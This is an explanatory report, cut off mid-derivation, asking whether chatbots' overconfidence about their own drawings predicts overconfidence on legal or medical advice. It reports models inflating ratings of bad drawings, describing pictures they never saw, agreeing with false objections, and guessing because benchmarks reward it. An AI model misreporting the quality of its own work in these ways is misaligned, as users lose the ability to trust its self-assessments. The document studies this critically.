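# Does an AI Model's Misjudgment of Its Visible Work Predict Misjudgment in Work Only Experts Can Check?

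## What the question asks and how self-assessment is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can judge their own work, which is called self-assessment. If a user asks how good its drawing is, or how likely its answer is to be right, the chatbot will give a grade, a percentage or a few words of reassurance. Researchers have studied self-assessment mostly on questions with known answers, where they can check whether the answers a model rates as 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time.

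Ordinary users encounter self-assessment in less controlled conditions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draw a bicycle. The chain isn't connected to the rear wheel and the front wheel is detached from the frame, but the chatbot describes the picture as clean and accurate. The user then asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit, and the chatbot answers just as confidently. The user can see that the chatbot misjudged its drawing but can't tell whether it has also misjudged its legal answer. Should the first misjudgment lower the user's trust in the legal answer, and by how much?

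Chatbots now give this kind of advice routinely. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 chatbots on situations from 65 court cases and found that 58.4% of the responses contained what courts treat as the practice of law. Four attorneys each read ten of the conversations and found incomplete, misleading and at times dangerous advice. They pointed in particular to the chatbots' failure to ask for facts on which the answer depended, an omission that a layperson is unlikely to notice.

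No published study seems to have measured directly whether the models that most misjudge their visible work also most misjudge work only experts can check. Developers seldom publish the data such a study would need. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no figures on whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy. The evidence is therefore partial, and what each piece can show depends on how its terms are defined.

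### Visible, expert-only and contested tasks

A visually checkable task is one whose result a layperson can judge by looking, such as a drawing, a count of objects or a seating plan. An expert-only task is one whose result only a specialist can judge reliably. The distinction has little to do with how difficult the task is. Laypeople can easily tell whether a drawing of a hand is convincing, even though hands are hard to draw. But most of them can't tell whether a stated deadline for filing a tax appeal is correct, even though it takes only one line to state.

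How an answer reads is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.08, across individual answers, between how relevant a model's answer was to the question and whether it was correct. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), laypeople rated AI answers of low accuracy about as highly as answers from doctors. Still, whether only experts can check an answer is a matter of degree. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people five chatbot replies that the researchers themselves, rather than clinicians, had labelled inaccurate. The share who thought a reply was accurate ranged from 11% for advice on heartburn to 36% for advice on a headache with disturbed vision.

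Tasks on which specialists disagree need separate treatment. HealthBench is a large collection of medical conversations in which physicians marked AI responses against written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones. Agreement also varies with the type of work. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports 67% agreement between physicians on one set of diagnostic cases and 95% on a set about managing patients.

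Every measure of overconfidence needs a count of right answers, and specialists can disagree on that count. If a model's confidence averages 90% over a hundred answers, and one specialist accepts 80 of them while another accepts 65, the model is overconfident by 10 points or by 25, depending on which specialist marks the answers. Automated marking does not solve this problem. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader's scores with those of human reviewers and found a correlation of 0.91 on legal exam answers but only 0.31 on analyses of real court cases.

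### Overconfidence and calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three signals of a model's confidence: the internal probabilities it assigns to the words it produces, the confidence it states, and behavior such as hedging or refusing to answer. These signals can diverge, and a chatbot user sees only the text. The natural signal for a layperson's question is therefore stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model gives in words or numbers when asked.

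Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. For a set of questions *Q*:

$$\text{overconfidence}(Q) = \text{conf}(Q) - \text{acc}(Q)$$

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to 11 models and six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

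An average can hide errors that cancel out. Expected calibration error (ECE) gets around this by sorting the *N* answers into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps without regard to sign:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions. On five it states 90% confidence and gets four right, and on the other five it states 50% and gets three right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, so its overconfidence is zero. Its ECE is 0.10, because it was 10 points overconfident in the first group and 10 points underconfident in the second. ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors, so a model that is always underconfident could equally have an ECE of 0.10. A user deciding how far to trust a model's advice needs to know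 whether it tends to be overconfident or underconfident.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example, each right answer at 90% scores 0.01, the wrong one at 90% scores 0.81, and each answer at 50% scores 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. The scores total 2.10 and average 0.21, and a lower average is better.

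If the model instead states 70% on all ten questions and again gets seven right, its ECE falls to zero, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also points out this weakness of ECE.

| | 90% on five answers (four right), 50% on five (three right) | 70% on all ten answers (seven right) |
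|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The Brier scores are equal because the score adds a penalty for miscalibration and subtracts resolution, the degree to which accuracy differs between the confidence groups. Here both terms are 0.01. ECE also fails to reflect differences in resolution in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three confidence signals with nearly the same ECE, between 0.036 and 0.043, although one had more than twice the resolution of another.

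### Discrimination and metacognitive efficiency

The last row of the table measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. The usual statistic is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. You draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation. The ten answers in the first column make 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. You would win the bet on 8 pairs, lose on 3 and tie on 10. Counting each tie as half a win gives 13 out of 21, or 0.62.

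Good discrimination can coexist with very poor calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who states 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. These ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled. Actual models tend to state high confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled three small models on mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below one half. Confidence on wrong answers was also concentrated near the top of the scale.

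AUROC has a flaw that matters for comparing drawings with legal advice: it tends to rise when the model is simply better at the task. Psychologists correct for this with metacognitive efficiency. In a task with two possible responses, they first measure how well the subject tells the two kinds of case apart:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve. They then work backwards from the confidence ratings. Meta-*d′* is the skill that an ideal observer would have needed to produce those ratings. The M-ratio divides one by the other:

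$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

With a *d′* of 2 and a meta-*d′* of 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, meaning that the confidence ratings capture only part of the information the subject had. Servajean and Servajean measured GPT-5 and two other models on three simple sentence-sorting tasks and got ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC had a correlation of 0.9 with skill at the task. When they compared one model on one task with a different model on another, the model with the higher AUROC had the lower M-ratio.

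The M-ratio is designed for tasks with two fixed responses, but most of what people ask chatbots is open-ended. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) argues that the ratio is not well defined for open-ended answers. He instead uses a measure from information theory, which divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. This measure is about 0.04 in the ten-answer example. The four models Cacioli tested scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions, with confidence taken from their internal word probabilities.

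### Why 9 out of 10 is not 90%

When a chatbot gives 90% as its chance of being right about a deposit, its confidence can be checked by counting, because about ninety of every hundred answers given with that confidence should be right. A rating of 9 out of 10 for a finished drawing can't be checked this way, because it doesn't imply that anything should happen nine times in ten. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (2025) makes the general point that calibration is well defined when the outcome is right or wrong, but that work remains to be done where quality comes in degrees.

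Researchers therefore compare a model's self-ratings with other measures, such as other judges' ratings. In an example from *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), the image-reading model DeepSeek-VL2 described a bow as a blowgun and gave its own caption 0.940, which was 0.121 above its usual score, while most other models scored the caption below their usual level. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) compares a model's average self-grade, from 0 to 5, on astronomical images it classified correctly with its average on those it got wrong. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) groups a system's 0-to-100 confidence scores and calculates the average rating, from 1 to 5, that experts gave each group. These methods can show that a model overrates its own work, or that it gives higher grades to better work. None of them produces a result in percentage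 points that could be compared with a figure for tax law.

An evaluator can instead ask the model for the probability that a stranger, shown the drawing, will agree that the chain joins the pedals to the rear wheel. The stranger's answer gives the drawing a right-or-wrong outcome, so all the formulas above apply.

### Size, ranking and single failures

"Does misjudgment carry over?" can mean several things. One is whether the size of a model's overconfidence carries over: if a model overrates itself by 20 points on counting, does it overrate itself by about 20 on tax law? We would expect this if models had a general overconfidence factor, a tendency to overrate themselves by a similar amount on every task, but it is not known whether they do. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their review *Metacognition in LLMs*, knew of no work on whether a single mechanism produces models' self-assessments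 in different domains. In any case, the hard-easy effect, overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones, would change the size whenever the two tasks differ in difficulty.

Or the question may be only whether models rank in the same order on both kinds of task, even if the size of their overconfidence changes. Suppose model A is overconfident by 30 percentage points on counting and 5 on tax law, and model B by 15 and 2. A is more overconfident on both, so a user who has seen only the counting results will correctly pick B for tax law, though the models differ there by only 3 points. But a user who subtracts 30 points from A's stated confidence on tax law will overcorrect. If A states 90% confidence in its tax answers, the user will conclude that 60% of them are right, when the true figure is 85%.

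Two models would rank in the same order on two measures half the time by chance, so a test needs many models. Han and colleagues compared 28, although they measured the quality of legal work, not self-assessment. Exam scores and scores on real cases had a Pearson correlation of 0.82, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a Spearman correlation of 0.71, which uses only the rank order. Some pairs still changed order. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than GLM-5.3 on the exams (84.6 to 75.8) but lower on the cases (73.6 to 83.1). A high correlation also doesn't mean that the two measures are similar in size. If every model's overconfidence on tax law were exactly a sixth of its overconfidence on counting, the Pearson correlation would be perfect, but nobody could use it to estimate overconfidence on tax law without first learning that ratio from tests marked by experts.

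The ranking also depends on which measure is used and how answers are marked. Cacioli describes one model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, and another that is right 80% of the time and states 95% when right and 60% when wrong. ECE favors the first, though only the second model's confidence helps a user tell which answers to doubt. In Cacioli's own study, the automatic marker had been rejecting correct answers because they were wordy. Correcting this moved a Mistral model from first to third of four in how informative its confidence was.

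The bicycle example also raises the question of whether one bad misjudgment makes the same model's next answer, on another subject, more likely to be wrong. The misjudgment may add nothing for someone who already knows the model's record in both fields. For someone who knows nothing about the model, it is weak evidence of what kind of model this is, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Research on human experts is another reason for caution. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research on clinical reasoning in which a doctor's performance on one case did not predict performance on the next, even though both cases were in medicine.

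## Informal demonstrations: chatbots that praise their own bad drawings

The bicycle in the first section is an invented example, but bloggers have been publishing real ones since 2023. In some, a chatbot praises its own plainly bad drawing. In others, it makes a bad drawing without commenting on it, so it hasn't misjudged anything.

### Janelle Shane's tests of 2023

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, asked three chatbots to make ASCII art, pictures built from typed characters, and to rate the results. ChatGPT gave its running unicorn 9 out of 10 and praised the "flowing lines and curves". Shane thought it looked like an elongated chickpea. Microsoft's Bing chat gave its own unicorn a 7, and Google's Bard gave a 10 to its drawing, a shape somewhere between a caterpillar, a crab and the head of a snake. ChatGPT also gave an 8 to its shark, a triangle with a line across it and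 a circle for an eye.

Shane never saw ChatGPT rate one of its drawings below 7, and nearly every change she asked for raised the rating. When she asked for a longer horn on a unicorn, ChatGPT put the same figure on a long, thin tripod and raised its rating from 8 to 9. When she asked for clearer fingers on a long jumper, it added one diagonal line and raised its rating from 9 to 9.5. The exception was a drawing already rated 10, which dropped to 9.5 after a change.

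Most of her requests were for "amazing" or "incredible" art. That wording may have inflated the ratings, but it can't explain all of them, because the few plainer requests she published still drew ratings of 7 and 8. A bigger problem is that almost all the drawings were bad. The ratings were clearly too high, but without some good drawings for comparison, the tests are weak evidence about whether the chatbots would rate good drawings higher than bad ones.

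Because people can disagree about how good a drawing of a unicorn is, Shane tested letters in a second post on AI Weirdness. She asked ChatGPT for the word "lies" in ASCII art. It produced letters that clearly read "SIP" and called them fairly accurate. When she asked if they read "SIP", it said no. Bard drew a mangled cow for the word "accuracy", rated it 8 out of 10 and praised the shapes of individual letters.

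She then pasted the "SIP" drawing into a new chat and asked ChatGPT what it said. ChatGPT answered "HELLO", and Bard answered "Google". Shane concluded that ChatGPT had repeated "lies" because the earlier conversation had established that reading and people in the conversations it learned from tend to stay consistent, not because it saw the letters in some peculiar way of its own. Without that history, it fell back on a common answer.

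The check used only one drawing and one new chat per chatbot, but it helps show whether ChatGPT could read the drawing and overrated it or couldn't read it at all. A rating alone can't show this. "HELLO" suggests that ChatGPT couldn't read the drawing. That doesn't excuse the rating, since a person who couldn't see a drawing would decline to grade it. An inability to read ASCII art has no obvious bearing on tax law, but a habit of grading work that one can't assess could affect any subject.

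In a third post on AI Weirdness, Shane turned to SVG, a format in which a picture is written as code. ChatGPT described one of its drawings as a pink pony with a blue mane and tail, a horn, wings and a star on its flank. The code produced a pink circle on a pink background, with staring eyes, wide nostrils, giant lips and four chins. For the "tears of joy" emoji, ChatGPT described a yellow face with teardrops, but the picture was two pink circles with a red diamond between them. Shane called this bluffing. ChatGPT gave no scores here, but anyone can check its descriptions against the pictures. However, ChatGPT was describing the code it had written and had not seen the pictures.

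### From unicorns to search engines

Shane ends both ASCII posts by discussing chatbots as search engines, which is how Microsoft and Google were then promoting them. In the first, she writes that it is no wonder chatbots are "lousy at playing search engine", and in the second, that it is astonishing anyone markets them as such. This is an early statement of the idea that visible failures reveal something about work that is harder to check.

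Her argument depends on her claim that the ratings are "based on the way ratings should sound" and not on any ability to judge the art. If a chatbot also answers a factual question by producing what an answer should sound like, its answers deserve no more trust than its ratings. But the user can't see the problem in a factual answer, because there is no drawing to look at.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the chatbots' ratings of their drawings to their accuracy about facts. A model trained mostly on text could have learned a lot about which statements are true but almost nothing about which arrangements of slashes look like a unicorn. Shane didn't test any search answers in these posts, so they provide evidence only about the drawings, and what they suggest about search is conjecture. She also didn't claim that the chatbot with the most inflated ratings would be the worst search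 engine. Bard rated its running unicorn 10 and Bing rated its own 7, but one drawing each is too few to rank the two chatbots on anything.

### Mislabeled pictures in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. The economist Gary Smith tested that description with three prompts, which he discussed in the Mind Matters article *What Kind of a "PhD-level Expert" Is ChatGPT 5.0?* In one, he asked for a picture of a possum with five body parts labeled. The possum was reasonable, but four of the five labels were wrong, including the nose label, which pointed to a leg, and the tail label, which pointed to a foot. Smith didn't ask GPT-5 to assess the picture, so the example doesn't show whether it would have misjudged its own work.

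Another prompt is more relevant because the mistake was harder to spot. Smith asked whether to borrow $24,000 for a car over one year at 10% or over 20 years at 1%. GPT-5 compared the total interest and recommended the one-year loan. It ignored the time value of money. A borrower who took the longer loan and invested the difference in payments would end up with more money at any return above 0.48%. A few readers, impressed by the confident tone, checked the arithmetic, found it nearly right and missed this error. The same model therefore failed both on a picture that anyone could check and on advice that some readers couldn't. But this was only one model answering three prompts, and the model didn't state how confident it was in any of its answers.

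Smith asked for another possum, but a typing error turned "possum" into "posse", and GPT-5 drew a group of cowboys. Mind Matters' *GPT 5.0 Doesn't Understand But Is Eager to Please* (2025) reports that the ear and shoulder labels pointed to hats, and a label reading "FAND" pointed to a knee. When Smith asked what a fand was, GPT-5 admitted the misspelling but not the misplaced arrow. He then asked about faults that weren't there, such as why the foot label pointed to a shoulder. GPT-5 replied "Good eye" and agreed that this was another mistake. It kept offering to line up all the arrows, and at least one of these corrections changed nothing.

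Here GPT-5 did assess its own work, and it accepted objections whether or not they were correct. In 2023, ChatGPT had done the reverse, defending "SIP" against a correct objection. In both cases, the verdict seems to have depended more on the conversation than on the picture. This makes it difficult to gauge a chatbot's judgment from a drawing, because asking for a rating may produce one that is too high, and suggesting a fault may lead the chatbot to admit to one that isn't there.

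A promise about the next attempt is also a kind of self-assessment. Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* (2025), a post on a linguistics blog, describes a picture with a stack of books whose spines read "Jonis Joyce" and "Tohi Morrison". After a complaint, GPT-5 acknowledged the garbled names and recommended adding the text separately, promising "exact, error-free spines". The next version read "SMAKESPEARE" and "TONI MOEKISON". The version after that had the names right, although nobody had pointed out the new errors.

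The blog's other examples contain no self-assessment. In Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), the writer asked GPT-5 for a cat and a human hand with labeled parts and again got good pictures with absurd labels. GPT-5 did better when he uploaded an existing image for it to label, though one commenter objected that it had still labeled an empty spot as a hand.

The best-known case of this kind came from the US government. On July 26, 2026, the State Department showed a map of Africa at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro, according to a Reuters photo caption in n-tv's *Falsche Afrika-Karte der US-Regierung sorgt für Empörung* (2026). The map named six countries, and the line from each name led to the wrong place, as DeFrank (2026) reported in *State Department Map Incorrectly Labels African Countries at AIDS Conference*. Nigeria, which has a coast, appeared landlocked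 in the Sahara, and Mozambique appeared in the Horn of Africa. Reuters, whose original report is reprinted in The Jerusalem Post's *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*, found a watermark in the image showing that it had been made with OpenAI's tools. The State Department said that a team member had changed the slides in haste.

Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) grouped the map with the possum and the posse. The map is evidence that labeling still goes wrong, but Reuters did not report what the chatbot told the team member or whether anyone asked it to check the map. The chatbot may have vouched for the labels, warned about them or made no comment. The case does show a failure of human checking, since a glance at an atlas would have been enough to catch the errors.

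### Newer models that look at what they drew

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Shane's draw-and-rate test on the models of 2026. Several people have done something related by letting a model view its own drawing and decide what to fix. The model now gets the picture as an image, which the chatbots of 2023 did not, so its misjudgments can't be explained by that limitation.

In *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, Glaser (2025) asked several models to draw an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle, a popular informal test. He told them to convert the code to an image, look at it, and improve it until they were satisfied. They stopped after three to six rounds. Claude Opus 4.1 added a chain connecting the pedals to the rear wheel, a sign that it had noticed what was missing. GPT-5-Codex began with a stack of pelican parts and added more of them. GPT-5.1, set to low reasoning effort, stopped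 after three rounds, implying that it was satisfied, although anyone could see that the bicycle was still broken. However, each model made only one series of drawings, and Glaser was the only judge.

In July 2026 the startup TryAI had four models copy the *Mona Lisa* and *The Starry Night* with simulated pencils. IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports that all eight copies ended with a lower similarity score than they had reached earlier. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its *Mona Lisa* 22 times, but the copy peaked at about the fifth attempt and then got worse. Claude Fable 5 looked at its drawing 27 times, and the score hardly changed after the fifth.

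That result doesn't show that the models misjudged their work all eight times. If a score fluctuated at random, the last of 22 values would be the highest only about one time in 22, so most runs would end below their peak whatever the model thought of its work. Commenters on the forum Hacker News noted that the models had no way to return to an earlier version, and that single runs prove little. A model could have recognized that it had spoiled the picture but been able only to draw over it. Gemini's long decline is stronger evidence of misjudgment, though it too could be a series of failed repairs. Like Shane, IBM's writer nevertheless ended by wondering how often models do the same on tasks where we can't see every revision.

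Some self-descriptions contain little praise. In *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) reproduced a year-old pelican by the earlier Haiku 4.5, which he said "sucked at drawing pelicans". Haiku 4.5 described the picture as having a bird with a round tan body and a pink beak. It didn't call the bird a pelican, and its only praise was the word "whimsical". Willison doesn't say how he asked for the description. His newer pelicans, by Haiku 5.5, had good bicycle frames at every setting except the lowest, so the pelican test now produces fewer failures for a model to misjudge. Other drawing tasks still produce failures. Diffbot's *Opus 4.8 can't draw the Cool S* shows Claude Opus 4.8 failing at a doodle familiar to schoolchildren, but doesn't include the model's own assessment of the result.

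### Why funny failures are a poor sample

Chatbots have praised their own drawings when the drawings were obviously wrong, and one described wings on a pony that it had drawn as a circle. A single good example is enough to prove that this failure exists, but these cases can't show how often it happens, because people share drawings when they are funny. Suppose one chatbot overrates 20 of its 1,000 drawings and another overrates 400, and users post the ten funniest from each. Readers will see ten ridiculous ratings from both and none of the sensible ones, so they can't tell which chatbot overrates its drawings twenty times as often.

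Selection can affect both which prompts are tested and which results get attention. Smith denied cherry-picking, and he reported every answer he got. But he had tested such models for years and was not surprised that GPT-5 had trouble with these prompts, so they were hardly a random sample of what people ask. Smith considered a question about rotated tic-tac-toe the most telling of the three, but the possum made people laugh, and Language Log took it up. The loan advice, which could have cost somebody money, attracted less attention.

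A fixed list of prompts, with every result reported, avoids much of this. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o the same 17 image prompts he had used eight months earlier, plus one new one, with three chances at each. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Willison, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Dylan Castillo, who wanted to know whether AI companies were training their models for the pelican test. Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times on seven models, for a total of 1,008 drawings. According to Willison, he found no sign that the models drew pelicans or bicycles any better than other animals and vehicles.

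Castillo used two other AI models to help evaluate the drawings and was not studying self-assessment. If he had also asked each model to rate its own work, and had people rate the same drawings, he could have calculated how often each model misjudged its work, across good drawings as well as bad ones. Shane's posts don't provide such a rate. It would still cover only visible work, not work that only experts can check.

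## Reasons to expect a link and reasons to doubt it

If someone measured how often each chatbot overrates its drawings, the results might help predict how often it overrates its legal advice, depending on why it misjudges its work. If training gives a chatbot a general habit of sounding sure, that habit should affect how it rates both. But a chatbot that overrates its drawings because it can't see them may not overrate its legal advice. There is evidence for both kinds of cause, and both may operate in the same model.

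### Scoring that rewards a confident guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who bluff on exams. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns an average of 0.1 points and admitting ignorance earns none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Developers use these scores to choose their methods and decide which models to release, so models keep guessing despite developers' efforts to stop them. Nine of the ten influential tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The ten tests cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair, among other subjects, so the pressure to guess isn't confined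 to one field.

Under a different scoring rule, where a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns none and "I don't know" earns *t* points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) stated this rule in the prompt and put 4,326 factual questions to four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more often as *t* rose, but when *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, they still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by never answering.

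This argument explains why models answer when they should decline, which is different from grading a finished drawing 9 out of 10. A model trained to hand in an answer whatever its doubts could plausibly also hand in a drawing without mentioning its doubts, but none of the ten tests involved drawing.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It measured confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the models' internal probabilities. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised expected calibration error by 13 points, and the chat format added almost 3 more. The increase varied widely between models, with error rising from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama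 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

This variation matters because a pressure that affected every model equally would make them all equally overconfident. A user can learn something about one chatbot's legal advice from its drawings only if training affected some models more strongly than others, and if the models it affected more on one task also tend to be those it affected more on the other. The MMLU results support the first condition but don't settle the second, because they are averages over all 57 subjects.

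### Extra confidence in their own answers

The same study tested whether models trust an answer more when it is their own. The researchers showed a model a question and a proposed answer, placing the answer either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. They measured confidence in three ways: the internal probability of the word "true", a percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points more confident the models were when the answer appeared as their own. The first four rows are averages over the six open models.

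| Questions | Probability of "true" | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so the model wouldn't have chosen most of the answers attributed to it. Since only one option could be right, its confidence in the four should have totaled 100%. The total averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

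Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model trusts its own process, so it treats having given an answer as a sign that it had reason to. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, which would have raised its confidence in the user's answers instead. But a model can have both tendencies. The user in this experiment only offered an answer, whereas Gary Smith objected to GPT-5's labels, and GPT-5 accepted his objections even when he was wrong.

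A chatbot's extra trust in its own work is a good candidate for a shared cause, because a drawing and a legal answer both appear in the conversation as its own. But the study covered only text questions with objectively right answers, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the task. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, Qwen3 30B had the largest gap of the six on multiple-choice MMLU (35 points) and the smallest on GSM8K (less than 1 point). The GSM8K gap may have been small because Qwen was already very sure of its school mathematics, whether or not the answers appeared as its own. Even so, Qwen's bias on either test would have been a poor predictor of its bias on the other.

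Experiments on error correction suggest the same. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often leave an error uncorrected in their own output but correct the same error when someone else presents it. The shortfall averaged 64.5%. Inserting a word that signals doubt into the model's output removed most of this shortfall, so the models could find the errors but usually didn't check for them. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively, when asked about them separately, though they had defended those mistakes while answering. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore proposes having a model review its work in a fresh session, where the work no longer appears as its own. A fresh session may not be enough for a drawing. When Shane pasted the "SIP" drawing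 into a new chat, ChatGPT no longer defended it as "lies" but still couldn't read it.

### Faults confined to pictures

When a model draws in SVG, it usually writes the code without seeing the picture take shape, which *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls "blind drawing". The model can produce valid code for a picture that makes no visual sense, and it struggles to track which shapes cover others. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) attributes the problem to training, during which models never see the images their code produces. It proposes turning the code into an image during training and rewarding the model when the image is close to the intended one.

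A remedy like this is a reason to think the two kinds of misjudgment have separate causes. If a company applied it to a model, the model would draw better and have fewer bad drawings to overrate, but the training wouldn't teach it tax law or make it more cautious about tax questions. Its overconfidence would fall on drawings but not on tax law, and a user who judged the model by its drawings would trust its tax advice too much.

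Letting a model look at its drawing helps only if it sees well. A model that can't tell whether a wheel touches a frame may put the wheel in the wrong place and then approve the result, so the same weakness can harm both the work and its review. But poor performance with images doesn't always come from poor vision. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as a picture of that text. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B got 94% right from text and 31% from pictures. When it first copied out the text in the picture and then solved the copied problem separately, it got 95%, so it could read the pictures. GPT-5.2 got about 96% from both text and pictures.

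After examining more than 5,000 errors, Sun and colleagues concluded that pictures led most of the models to skip step-by-step reasoning. Their answers were 8.6 to 85 times shorter. Because this fault appears with images, it favors separate causes for misjudgment of visible work and of work only experts can check. However, a model that skips steps when it sees a picture might also skip them when a legal question looks easy. The study measured accuracy rather than self-assessment, and reading printed words is easier than judging whether a bicycle would hold together.

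Counting letters is an example that doesn't involve pictures. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found the one D. Invented facts have a different cause. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before post-training. A model would have the same problem with an obscure filing deadline that its training text mentioned only once, and spelling out words wouldn't help.

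These faults mostly explain why the work is wrong, whereas the scoring argument explains why a model is confident anyway. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a link could arise from differences in accuracy alone. For example, several models might state 90% confidence in everything. If the models that draw best are also the most accurate on law, the least overconfident models on drawings will also be the least overconfident on law, even though all of them state the same confidence. The link would be real, but a user could have found it by looking at the drawings and ignoring what the models said about them.

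### How strong a link would a general factor produce?

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let $O_{it}$ be the overconfidence of model *i* on task *t*, in percentage points, and treat it as the sum of three parts:

$$O_{it} = \mu_t + g_i + s_{it}$$

The task effect $\mu_t$ is the same for every model, and is large if all models tend to overrate themselves on that task. The general factor $g_i$ differs between models but is the same on every task. The specific part $s_{it}$ applies to one model on one task, such as a particular model's difficulty with bicycle frames. We assume that $g_i$ and $s_{it}$ average zero across models, that they are unrelated to each other, and that the specific parts for different tasks are unrelated.

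To find the correlation between drawing (task 1) and tax law (task 2), take each model's difference from the average on each task. The average on a task is just $\mu_t$, so subtracting it leaves $g_i + s_{i1}$ for drawing and $g_i + s_{i2}$ for tax law. Multiplying these gives $g_i^2$ plus three products of unrelated quantities, which average zero across models. The covariance is therefore the variance of the general factor, $\sigma_g^2$. The variance on each task is $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_s^2$, and dividing the covariance by it gives the correlation:

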